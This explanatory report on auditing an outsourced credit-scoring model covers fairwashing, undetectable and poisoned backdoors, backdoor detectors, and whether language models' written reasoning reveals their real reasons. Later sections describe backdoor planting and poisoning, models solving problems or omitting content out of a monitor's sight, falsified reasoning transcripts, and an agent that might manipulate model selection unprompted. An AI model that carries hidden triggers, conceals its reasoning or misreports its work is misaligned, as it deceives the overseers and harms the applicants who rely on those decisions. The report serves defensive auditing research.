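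Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg treat an explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should hold inside it. For example, the vendor might say that it refuses everyone with at most three years of history and an income of at most $30,000. Under the invented formula, however, an applicant at the top of both ranges with an unlisted postcode scores 0.53 and would be approved. If the auditor finds 40 people in the region and the lender approved ten of them, the rule is wrong for about 25 per cent, a share called the *local loss*. The auditor chooses how much local loss to accept, say 10 per cent, and tries to estimate the *explainability loss*, which is the proportion of all applicants whose explanations exceed that limit.

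The auditor needs other people inside the region to estimate a local loss. Suppose every region covers one applicant in 10,000. A sample of 2,000 applicants would contain, on average, 0.2 other people in any region, so the auditor would have nobody to test most explanations against. The auditor would need a sample of about 500,000 applicants to find 50 people in a region.

Combining weak evidence from many regions doesn't solve this in general. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that every auditing method needs a sample roughly proportional to 1/λ for some models and explanations, where λ is the share of applicants in the smallest region. With a smaller sample, the method's estimate in those cases will be wrong at least a third of the time. They also give a method whose required sample grows at about the same rate, so auditing is feasible when the regions are large. The constants in these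 results are loose, so the results are more useful for showing how the required sample grows than for predicting the size of a particular audit.

The regions tend to shrink as the number of inputs grows. The paper illustrates this with invented data on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. If an explanation for a person on the outer sphere draws a straight boundary within a ball around that person, then either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is one person in 81 with five inputs, one in 19,683 with ten, and about one in 1.2 billion with 20.

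Real loan applications don't lie on spheres, and their inputs overlap, so an auditor of a credit model may face a milder problem. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that, for simple tabular data, one method, Anchors, can give explanations that an auditor can check. They consider the problem most serious for images and other data with very many inputs. They conclude that groups of users without access to the model can never guarantee that it is trustworthy. SHAP falls outside their analysis because its explanations don't specify a region or a rule. The phrase "credit history too short" doesn't specify one either, so the lender's applicants couldn't run this check even with a million letters.

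An auditor who could submit applications could fill a region deliberately instead of waiting for people to turn up in it. The auditor would still need to know what real applicants in that region look like, and would have to rely on the vendor's answers. Even a perfect result would establish only that the explanations match the model, and an explanation that matches can still hide information. Every row in the SHAP table matches the formula exactly, including the one that hides the postcode.

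### Experiments on fairwashing and its detection

In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) named the practice of creating the false impression that a model is fair. They tested, on census income records and records of Florida defendants, whether a company could explain an unfair model with a simple list of rules that gave mostly the same decisions but looked fairer.

In one scenario, a group of people complained and the company had to give them all the same explanation. On the income data, the model's rate of favourable decisions differed by 13 percentage points between men and women. The rules chosen as the explanation matched 91 per cent of the model's decisions but showed a gap of about 6 points. On the defendants' data, the rules reduced the apparent racial gap from 17 points to 8 but matched only 75 per cent of decisions. An auditor who compared those rules with the decisions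 would find many mismatches, but these alone would not prove bad faith, because simplified explanations always have some.

Individual complaints were easier to answer because the company needs to match only one decision, which gives it far more explanations to choose from. The experiment covered 2,634 women and 285 black defendants who had received unfavourable decisions from a model that treated the groups unequally among people similar to them. For every one of them, the researchers found rules that gave the same decision as the model and looked fairer. On the income data, these rules showed no gap between the groups.

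In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) found that explanations designed to make an unfair model look fair to one group of people could also justify later decisions about people outside that group, and that these explanations carried over to other models. They concluded that fairwashing would be difficult to detect in practice.

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models that made decisions about real people solely by race or sex, but were designed so that the two explanation methods would make them look innocent. They tested the models on the German Credit dataset, records of defendants and crime figures for American communities, and reported that standard versions of LIME and SHAP did not flag race or sex as important for any test case. The models were deliberately extreme, and an auditor who received the models'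 true decisions and counted them by group would have seen the discrimination immediately. This supports Bordt and colleagues' advice to test the decisions directly.

Detection has since improved, within limits. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews two ways to audit simplified models that a company offers as explanations. An auditor can measure how much apparent fairness varies among simplified models that match the original about equally well. If the range is wide, the company had room to choose one that looks fairer. The auditor can also check whether the explanation matches the model much better for one group than for another. A large gap may indicate fairwashing, although any imperfect explanation will show some difference.

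*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) repeated Slack and colleagues' experiment and scored the explanations with a measure called AXE. The correct explanations always scored better on average than the manipulated ones. This is encouraging, but the researchers knew which explanations were correct and could compare the two sets. The lender's auditor would have only the vendor's explanations and would need to know what score to expect from an honest vendor.

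*Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey, reports a proof that fairwashing remains possible even if everyone can see the model's predictions, as long as the auditor relies on post-hoc explanations and doesn't inspect the model. It also reports that detecting fairwashing is NP-hard under certain assumptions, so no known method can solve every case quickly. These results mean that an auditor who finds no sign of fairwashing can't certify that there was none, though they don't rule out catching a careless vendor.

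### Proving that the vendor followed the method

A vendor could show that it calculated an explanation correctly without revealing its model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) does this for the explanation method LIME with a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic proof that reveals nothing except that a statement is true. This would prevent the vendor from making a decision with one model and explaining it with a fairer-looking one.

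Before any applications arrive, the vendor publishes a commitment that fixes its model's weights without revealing them, like the digest in the hidden-sample audit. It also publishes LIME's settings or commits to them. With each application, the applicant's software sends a random number. The vendor combines this number with a secret number it has already committed to and uses the result to generate LIME's artificial applications, so neither side can pick convenient ones. The vendor then returns the decision, the explanation and the proof. The proof covers the model's answers to all the artificial applications and shows that the formula LIME fitted to them is very close to the best possible one.

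On a server with 64 processors, the vendor needed up to about 1.5 minutes to generate each proof. Each proof was at most 13 kilobytes, and the applicant could check it in about 0.12 seconds. If the lender refused 10,000 people a month, generating the proofs would occupy one such server for up to about 250 hours, which is affordable. A variant that explains the nearest point at which the decision changes took nearly five minutes per proof.

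However, the models were tiny. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, or fewer than a thousand weights by a rough count, and the other models were forests of five or six decision trees. Converting the networks to numbers the proof system could handle lowered their accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Each proof covered 300 runs of the model on artificial applications, and each run would take more computation with a larger model. The results show that the method is practical for a very small credit model, but not yet for a large one.

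Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a vendor could train a model to make biased decisions while producing explanations that look harmless. The proof would confirm only that the vendor had calculated the misleading explanation correctly. Ruling this out would require a further proof about how the vendor trained the model. Other researchers have studied such proofs, but ExpProof doesn't include one.

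The proof also can't show that LIME was a good choice or that its settings were fair, since the vendor may have tried many options before committing to one. A similar proof for SHAP would pass even if the reference group were made up only of people from the listed postcodes. The proof would be much more useful if a regulator prescribed the settings.

In the lender's case, applicants would also find it difficult in practice to verify a proof, because they would need to know exactly which data the vendor fed into the model, including any records it added from a credit bureau. They would also need to confirm that everyone had received the same commitment, and the vendor would have to publish a new commitment after every update.

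### When a language model writes out its reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. Suppose the vendor replaces its scoring model with a language model that reads an applicant's bank statements, reasons in writing and recommends a refusal. The written reasoning may be part of how the model reached its recommendation, unlike LIME's explanation. If the language model only writes letters about another model's decisions, its text is a more fluent post-hoc explanation.

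Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reports what actually led to the answer. The best reason to expect faithfulness is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without writing down its steps, so the essential steps must appear in the text. This reason becomes less convincing as models learn to solve harder problems without writing anything down, and as they get better at controlling what they write.

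In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that the leading reasoning models had little control over their written reasoning, and called this reassuring for safety. But OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) found that models solve more problems without written steps as their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some design changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call the abilities to solve problems without written steps and to control written reasoning imperfect measures, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

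The UK's AI Security Institute reported similar trends on 2 December. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable, and found many of them weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives an example. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes.

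Judging a loan application probably takes less reasoning than a 40-minute competition problem, although the two tasks are hard to compare. A model this capable may therefore be able to decide on a loan before writing anything, and its text could then omit the real reason without affecting the decision.

The institute also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. According to 凤凰网科技, the finding applies only to models that received explicit instructions, and the institute gave no figure for how often this happens in ordinary use. Explicit instructions may matter most for an audit, because a vendor writes its model's standing instructions, which the lender may never see, and could tell the model never to mention postcodes. The reasoning behind a loan decision would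 also be far shorter than the lengths at which the models struggled.

Both organisations are mainly concerned with catching harmful actions, and neither set of results measures how often a model gives the true reason for a refusal. An auditor could test this more directly by submitting the same application twice, changing only the postcode. If the recommendation repeatedly changes with the postcode but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a factor that mattered. This test needs only black-box access, but it also depends on honest answers.

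A developer may show operators and auditors only a summary of the model's reasoning, for example to keep competitors from copying the model. The summary is itself a post-hoc explanation, and the developer controls what it leaves out. If the full reasoning included a loan applicant's postcode but the summary mentioned only a short credit history, the lender would have no way to know about the omission. An auditor should therefore ask for the full reasoning behind a random sample of decisions and compare it with the summaries.

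The full text may not be genuine either, as the falsified transcripts in OpenAI's July 2026 incident show. Researchers are developing probes that look for signs of lying in a model's activations. These probes would not depend on the text, but auditors would need white-box access to use them.

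## What control over training can hide from an audit

A vendor that controls training could shape an audit's results in its own favour even if it answers every test query honestly and explains every refusal truthfully. It might choose the model that suits it from many equally accurate ones. It might also train the model to misbehave only in rare cases that an auditor is unlikely to try. The vendor would do this before the audit starts, and the model's answers may show no trace of it.

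### Equally accurate models that disagree

Two models can make the same number of mistakes but make them about different people. In records of American defendants, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, found two models of similar accuracy whose predictions differed in 17 per cent of cases. In another set of records, models of nearly equal accuracy gave conflicting predictions for 73 per cent of African-American defendants and 37 per cent of white ones.

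When equally accurate models disagree about a person, the data don't settle the answer, so it may depend on chance. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports medical predictions that depended on the random seed, a number that determines the random choices in training. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) reviews earlier research reporting that people near the decision cut-off are especially exposed to this arbitrariness. A lender will struggle to justify a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

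Upstart's monitor used this freedom to look for a less discriminatory model that predicted about as well. But a vendor can also use it to get the results it wants. In *Adversarial Multiplicity*, Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026) measured how far a vendor could shift results this way.

Chou and colleagues distinguish "hard manipulation", in which the developer edits a finished model to change particular results, from "soft manipulation", in which it trains many models honestly and keeps the one it prefers. They mostly accepted only models whose error was within 1 per cent of that of a model chosen in good faith. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For a loan, the outcome is 1 if the borrower repaid and 0 if not.

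Changing one person's score barely affects an average like this. Suppose the lender's vendor tests its model on 2,000 past borrowers and gets a Brier score of 0.20, so the squared errors add up to 400. Raising one defaulter's score from 0.48 to 0.52 turns a refusal into an approval but adds only 0.04 to the total, or 0.01 per cent. Raising it to 0.90 would add about 0.15 per cent.

In four public datasets, Chou and colleagues could use editing to reverse the decision about any one person in the validation data, with a single exception, without changing anyone else's result or exceeding the 1 per cent limit. Larger changes were harder in the German Credit data, where the validation set had only 200 people, so each counted for more. They could push only 30 per cent of the scores in that dataset as far as 0.9 or 0.1, compared with at least 91 per cent in the others.

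To study choice among honest models, they trained more than 2,300 models on each dataset. They then counted the people for whom at least one acceptable model reversed the good-faith model's decision:

| Data | People tested | Reversible, error within 1% | Same, with further checks | Reversible, error within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 1,899 | 12.8% | 9.3% | 61.9% |
| COMPAS (defendants) | 563 | 38.4% | 22.9% | 75.8% |
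| Census income | 9,761 | 4.6% | 3.4% | 18.3% |
| German Credit | 200 | 48.5% | 35.0% | 68.5% |

The further checks covered how well each model ranked people, how accurate its probabilities were overall, and how evenly it treated groups. These checks made reversals rarer on every dataset but never eliminated them.

No single model would reverse all these decisions at once. A vendor that scores thousands of applicants with one model can't tailor it to each of them, so these figures overstate what the vendor could do in everyday lending. The risk is greater after a dispute has begun. If a refused applicant sues, the vendor could look for an equally accurate model that also refuses them and present it as confirmation. Chou and colleagues add that this could happen without anyone intending it, since an AI coding agent told to improve some metric might make such a choice unprompted.

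### Which disclosures reveal each practice

Chou and colleagues also set out what an auditor would need to discover each practice:

| What the auditor receives | Editing a finished model | Choosing among honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation and outputs | Not revealed | Not revealed |
| Also black-box testing | Not revealed | Not revealed |
| Also training data and code | Revealed | Not revealed |
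| Also a plan registered in advance | Revealed | Revealed |

Black-box testing fails to detect the edit because the edited model answers consistently and the auditor has no original to compare it with. An auditor with the data and code can retrain the model and see that the result differs. But retraining doesn't reveal that the vendor chose one model from many, because the chosen model does come from the disclosed data and code. The evidence of that choice is the other 2,000 models, which the vendor has no duty to mention.

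This table is based on reasoning, not measurements. It assumes that developers will describe their methods vaguely but won't lie outright, and that an auditor who retrains an honest model gets the same model back. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) points out that XGBoost, a popular method for building models from decision trees, can give different results on different hardware because of rounding. An auditor should therefore expect small differences and focus on whether the disputed applicant's score has changed much more than other people's.

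Existing rules are rarely strict enough. Chou and colleagues reviewed 54 laws, regulations, guidance documents and standards in ten fields, including credit scoring, insurance and hiring. Every field required some documentation. In most, a regulator or court could ask for black-box tests and sometimes obtain training data or source code. None required *pre-registration*, in which the developer records before training which models it will try and how it will choose among them.

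Drug trials already work this way, and Chou and colleagues recommend it for one-off analyses such as expert evidence in court. This approach suits a lending vendor less well, because the vendor keeps retraining its model and may change what the model is meant to predict. For such models, they recommend keeping dated versions so that a court examines the same version that made the decision.

Pre-registration would also be weaker evidence in lending than in medicine. Researchers register a drug trial before its results exist, but the vendor already has years of repayment records. It could search them privately and then register a plan that leads to the model it wants. The auditor could confirm that the vendor followed the plan but not that it wrote the plan without knowing the result. Requiring the vendor to include records that arrive after registration would make the outcome harder to arrange.

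Another idea is to use outcome data to resolve disagreements between two models. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proposes a method that finds groups of people on whom the models disagree, compares both models' predictions with the actual outcomes, and corrects the model that is further off. Chou and colleagues tested it against models they had picked to reverse decisions. The good-faith decision prevailed in about half to three-quarters of cases on three datasets, but in only a fifth of cases on the census data, where the two models usually still disagreed after the corrections.

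### Backdoors that tests cannot find

A *backdoor* is behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only on a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan model. A dishonest company could train the model to approve any application after a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, then sell the secret to applicants. The bank would test the model on its own data and find it as accurate as promised.

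Goldwasser and colleagues proved that black-box testing can't rule out a backdoor in any kind of model. A developer can always make a backdoored version such that, without the secret key, nobody with a realistic amount of computing power can find an input on which it differs from the original. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures (codes that software uses to confirm who sent a message) exist. Finding such an input would be as hard as forging a signature.

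Goldwasser and colleagues also considered an auditor who has the weights and the training data. This result is more alarming but covers far fewer models. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that transforms the data with randomly chosen waves before fitting a simple formula, and to a type of neural network with one hidden layer of random units. The first proof relies on the assumption that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. The second relies on the assumption that a tightly connected group of points hidden in a large random graph is hard to find. Neither proof covers large language models or the tree-based models common in finance, and the researchers leave open whether other popular methods have the same weakness.

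In these white-box cases, the developer uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A proof that it followed the method would therefore not be enough unless the auditor also supplied or checked those numbers. Such a proof also requires a client who can specify the training method, and the lender hires its vendor because it lacks that expertise.

Trying to remove a possible backdoor without finding it may not work either. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a signature-based backdoor can survive further training. Adding random noise to each application can neutralise a backdoor, but only if the lender knows roughly how much the trigger changes the application. These theorems establish what a capable and dishonest developer could do, but they are not evidence that any vendor has done it.

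### Poisoned training data

Outsiders can also plant backdoors by getting harmful examples into the data that a developer collects, which is called *data poisoning*. Language models are exposed to this because they learn largely from the web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues at Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Poisoned documents in the training data taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a fairly harmless stand-in for worse behavior.

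The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 in models of every size tested, even though the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The number of poisoned examples also determined whether the backdoor worked in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

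The 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text, so they would be very hard to find by sampling. If the other documents were about as long, an auditor who read 10,000 at random would have a 1.6 per cent chance of seeing a poisoned one. The auditor would have to read about 430,000 to have an even chance.

Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the safety training that developers normally do before release. In one of their smaller experiments, continued training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor. Training a model to produce more complicated behaviour than gibberish might also take more documents. The finding matters mainly for any language model in the vendor's product, because the lender's scoring model learns from repayment records, which outsiders have far less opportunity to alter.

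An outsider who can only contribute training examples is also easier to defeat than a dishonest developer. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned data can't have the kind of secrecy that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Because the model learned from examples which inputs should set off the behaviour, an auditor with the weights and as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct.

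An auditor who merely suspects a backdoor has none of the examples, and may get them only from adversarial testing or after the backdoor has caused harm. The proof also doesn't cover a developer who alters the weights directly or controls the randomness of training.

### How well detectors work in 2026

Several groups have built detectors that need no examples of the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that works because language models tend to memorise the examples used to plant a backdoor and can be made to repeat fragments of them. The scanner needs the model's files, so the lender couldn't use it on a model that stays on the vendor's servers.

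*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models whose trigger produced a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 per cent. The scanner is less reliable when the trigger produces varied output, such as insecure code. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner on a backdoor involving an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor.

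*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested detection on a collection of about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion weights. In one test, the researchers tried about 24,000 candidate words and ranked them by how often each set off the harmful behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases, but the researchers had put it on the list themselves and knew which behaviour to look for. Three methods that had to search for the trigger never found it. Some models misbehaved in response to so many ordinary words that a high rank was weak evidence that a word was the trigger, though Hughes and colleagues note that such a model is suspicious anyway.

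One of their backdoors made the model negative whenever a particular person came up in conversation, without needing a trigger word. In a system that reads loan applicants' bank statements, the equivalent might be a particular employer, and an auditor would have to suspect that employer before thinking to test it.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that found part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models, without running the models. In eight models trained to resist the method, the weights still contained traces of the trigger, but the method no longer ranked the trigger first overall.

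Black-box detection is also possible for some language models. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, fed each model's output back to it as the next input, which made the text drift towards the data used in fine-tuning. They found backdoors in five of six models. Only 19.2 per cent of starting prompts led to a backdoor, but 92 per cent of the alarms were correct. If prompts succeeded independently, 20 of them would expose a model almost 99 per cent of the time. But the method found no backdoor in the sixth model, so some backdoors are probably much harder to reach than others. The method also can't work on the lender's scoring model, because that model returns a number instead of text.

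Other detectors watch for triggers while the model is in use. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.987 to 0.992 for detecting a simple trigger in a model with 8 billion weights. The vendor would have to run such a detector on its own servers, so it offers little protection if the vendor planted the backdoor.

All these tests used backdoors planted for the purpose, mostly in fairly small models. An auditor who finds a working trigger has strong grounds to reject a model, but one who finds nothing has learned much less, because a backdoor of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues describe would be designed to avoid detection.

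### Who can answer for the training data

If an auditor can't find a backdoor in the model, the next step is to ask where the model came from. Suppose the vendor sells the lender a product that uses a language model to read bank statements. One company trained the base model on web text and released its weights. A second fine-tuned it on financial documents, and a third compressed the result to run on cheaper computers. The vendor built its product on the compressed model. The auditor asks what data shaped the model.

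The lender can only pass the question on. The vendor knows which file it downloaded and what examples it added. The company that fine-tuned the model can list its financial documents but has no record of what the base model learned from. The base model's developer has that record, but even an honest developer may not know that 250 of its 150 million documents are harmful. Everyone could answer truthfully and the auditor still wouldn't know whether the data were safe. The documentation the EU requires from developers of general-purpose models doesn't solve this, because the developer doesn't have to vouch for every document.

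A signature on the weights is one partial remedy. It proves that a file came from whoever holds the signing key and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show what the model learned, so a poisoned model can carry a valid signature.

The signature may not cover the file the vendor runs. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections of compressed language models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. None recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate its file exactly from the original weights, partly because the file format has no place to record the computing environment. When Liu and Tsai worked out two missing settings for four of the collections, they recreated seven of eight files bit for bit, so better record-keeping could largely fix the problem. An exact match would prove that the company that compressed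 the model hadn't tampered with it, but wouldn't rule out tampering in the original weights.

A component inventory, or *AI bill of materials*, lists the models, datasets and software in a system. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) includes a sample inventory for a model that predicts cancer risk. The inventory gives a hash of the model's file, which is a digest like the one in the hidden-sample audit, but only a name and an identifying number for the training data. An auditor can check the file against its hash but has to trust the producer about which data it used to train the model.

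Provenance records describe how a file was made. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) explains that a record in the SLSA format can show who built the file, with what settings and from what parts, while a record in the in-toto format can support a claim about a single step. It warns against treating any of these records as automatic proof that a system is safe.

Such records are more convincing if someone other than the developer creates them. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a prototype platform that trains the model itself, computes hashes of the data and the result, and signs the record. This works only because customers can't run their own code on the platform, which would let them falsify the record. A vendor whose business depends on its own training methods would probably refuse those terms unless a regulator insisted. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026)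 suggests the less restrictive safeguard of entering hashes of the training data in a permanent log before training starts. The developer couldn't later claim to have used different data, but the auditor would still need to see the data to judge its quality.

### Proving how a model was trained

A *proof of training* can show that a model came from a particular dataset while keeping both secret. The vendor commits to the data and the model, then uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that an agreed training method produced the model from the data. Melissaris and colleagues built the first such proof for XGBoost and tested it on three datasets, including one of credit-card defaults. They had to replace XGBoost's usual arithmetic with simpler arithmetic, but accuracy stayed within 1 per cent of the standard version.

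A proof of training would expose a vendor that edited its model afterwards, because the edited model would no longer be what the method produces. The vendor could still train 2,000 models honestly and submit a proof for its favourite. The proof also would not show that the data were genuine. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explains that such proofs hold only relative to the dataset the developer committed to. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that lets auditors query the committed material further. With a similar system, the lender's auditor could ask what share of the training records came from certain postcodes without seeing any record.

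If secrecy is the only obstacle, the lender's auditor may not need this cryptography. The auditor could sign a confidentiality agreement and retrain the model on the vendor's premises, since a credit model of this kind usually takes little compute to train.

Large language models require far too much computation for that, and also for proofs of their full training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image-recognition network. At that rate, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years, and each step of a large language model involves much more computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) proposes proofs for only the fine-tuning stage, which is shorter, but these don't prove how the base model was trained.

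Liang and colleagues suggest proving how a model performs instead of how the developer trained it. The developer first commits to the finished model. The auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves what score the committed model gets on them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the main operations separately, rather than in one complete proof, took 131 seconds, and the auditor could check the result in under half a second. The auditor would learn nothing about the training data, but the developer couldn't adapt the model to the test.

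A developer who knows the test data before finishing training can choose training data that produces a misleadingly high test score. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a model that received a valid cryptographic certificate of more than 99 per cent accuracy but was less than 30 per cent accurate on new data of the same kind. The cryptography itself worked correctly. Six of the nine published certification schemes the paper reviewed were at least partly vulnerable.

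Their solution is to use test data that are independent of both the model and its training data, and to collect new data for each audit. The lender can do this easily because it receives new applications every day. It could ask the vendor to commit to a model on the first of the month, then test that model on applications that arrive afterwards. This would expose a model that the vendor had tuned to an old test set, but it would be very unlikely to expose a backdoor, because an ordinary month's applications would almost certainly not contain the trigger.

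## Experiments on how much access an auditor needs

An auditor who doubts a vendor's answers will want to look inside the model, and the vendor will usually want to prevent this. For years, both sides relied on reasoning and isolated examples. Researchers have recently begun to test how much access auditors need by giving them different amounts of access to models with known faults and counting how often the auditors are right.

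### The argument over black-box audits

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone can't support a rigorous audit. The auditor can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter, and the finding depends on those guesses. The auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If the lender's vendor put a filter in front of its scoring model to catch odd-looking applications, the auditor would see only the combined result and wouldn't know how the model treats an application the filter misses. When the auditor finds a fault, the developer can train the model on the failing examples, but this may not fix the cause.

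An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would change the output, and use this to search for failures instead of relying on trial and error. They can also perturb the activations, or fine-tune the model to see whether an ability that the developer trained away comes back. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on the closed chatbots GPT-4 and Claude 2 were developed on an open model. This supports white-box methods, but it also means that an auditor who can only query a model can sometimes use attacks that those methods found on another.

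Cen and Alur argue that any audit needs at least black-box access, meaning the ability to query the model. Queries expose no code or training data, which removes much of the vendor's reason to object. The auditor can test cases that haven't come up yet, such as loan applicants from a region where a lender has not yet opened. The same test works on any model with the same inputs and outputs, so a regulator could run it on every vendor's model and repeat it after each update. They concede that queries reveal nothing about a developer's intentions, which matter in much of American law, or about whether the developer followed good practice.

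Both papers accept that some audits need more than queries, so they disagree less than this suggests. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever the stakes call for more scrutiny. Cen and Alur want the auditor to work out what further evidence the question requires. They treat an audit as a statistical test, in which the auditor starts from a presumption and asks what evidence would overturn it.

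The choice of presumption affects how much data the vendor will hand over. Suppose a rule allows a gap of up to 5 points, and the vendor releases 100 decisions from each group. The decisions show a gap of 9 points, with a margin of error of about 14. If the auditor presumes compliance, the vendor passes because the evidence is too weak to show a breach. If the auditor presumes a breach, the vendor fails because the data can't rule out a gap above 5 points. With 1,000 decisions from each group, a 9-point gap would be just enough to show a breach in a one-sided test at the 5 per cent level. A vendor presumed compliant therefore has a good reason to release very little data. Cen and Alur see this incentive in New York City's hiring law, under which bias audits must be "statistically significant" but nothing specifies what the auditor should presume.

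This approach suits approval rates, where the auditor knows what to measure. It is less helpful for an auditor looking for something they can't describe in advance, such as a backdoor.

### Trading access against queries and computing power

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much extra access helps an auditor. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied how much of the audited model a probe could see, how many queries it could use and how large it was (their measure of computing power). At the lowest level of access, a probe saw only the model's answer. Higher levels added the raw score behind the answer (or, for language models, the probabilities of the words) and then the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the one nearest the output.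 They trained the probe 64 times for each combination of access, queries and size. If two combinations perform equally well, an auditor can make up for having less of one resource by using more of another.

| | Estimating a fairness gap | Detecting falsified answers | Detecting a language model's lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four models with 24 to 72 billion weights |
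| Number of queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each classifier | Between 100 and 3,000 transcripts for each model |
| Effect of more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | First hidden layer adds 0.13 to AUROC; each later one adds 0.01 or less |
| Effect of more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Helps up to about 100 queries | Adds 0.17 to AUROC without hidden layers, 0.06 with them |
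| Effect of a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Rarely helps | Adds at most 0.035 to AUROC with 3,000 transcripts |

**Fairness gaps.** The researchers trained the classifiers on invented data with five inputs, one of which was the person's group, and pushed some classifiers towards fairness and others away from it. Access to the classifiers' internals barely helped the probes, because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which a black-box auditor already has. The lender's auditor would therefore probably learn more about the gap from another 1,000 applicants than from the weights.

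The benefit of computing power is harder to apply to a real audit. An auditor can find the gap between two approval rates by subtraction, which takes almost no computing power, but the probe had to learn from examples how to estimate it. Larger probes may have done better partly because they learned this better. They may also have learned patterns common to the 1,155 classifiers they trained on, which would help them estimate the gap from a small sample. An auditor examining one vendor's model doesn't have a collection of classifiers like this to train a probe on.

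**Falsified answers.** In this experiment, a dishonest developer returned the model's response to the closest input that had received the opposite answer with similar confidence. In the lender's case, the auditor would submit an application that the model refuses and receive the approval given to a similar application. A probe that saw only the answer performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries, because a yes or no doesn't show which application produced it. On average, the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC and the last hidden layer added 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first layer added another 0.05, plausibly because it retains information about the input that later layers lose.

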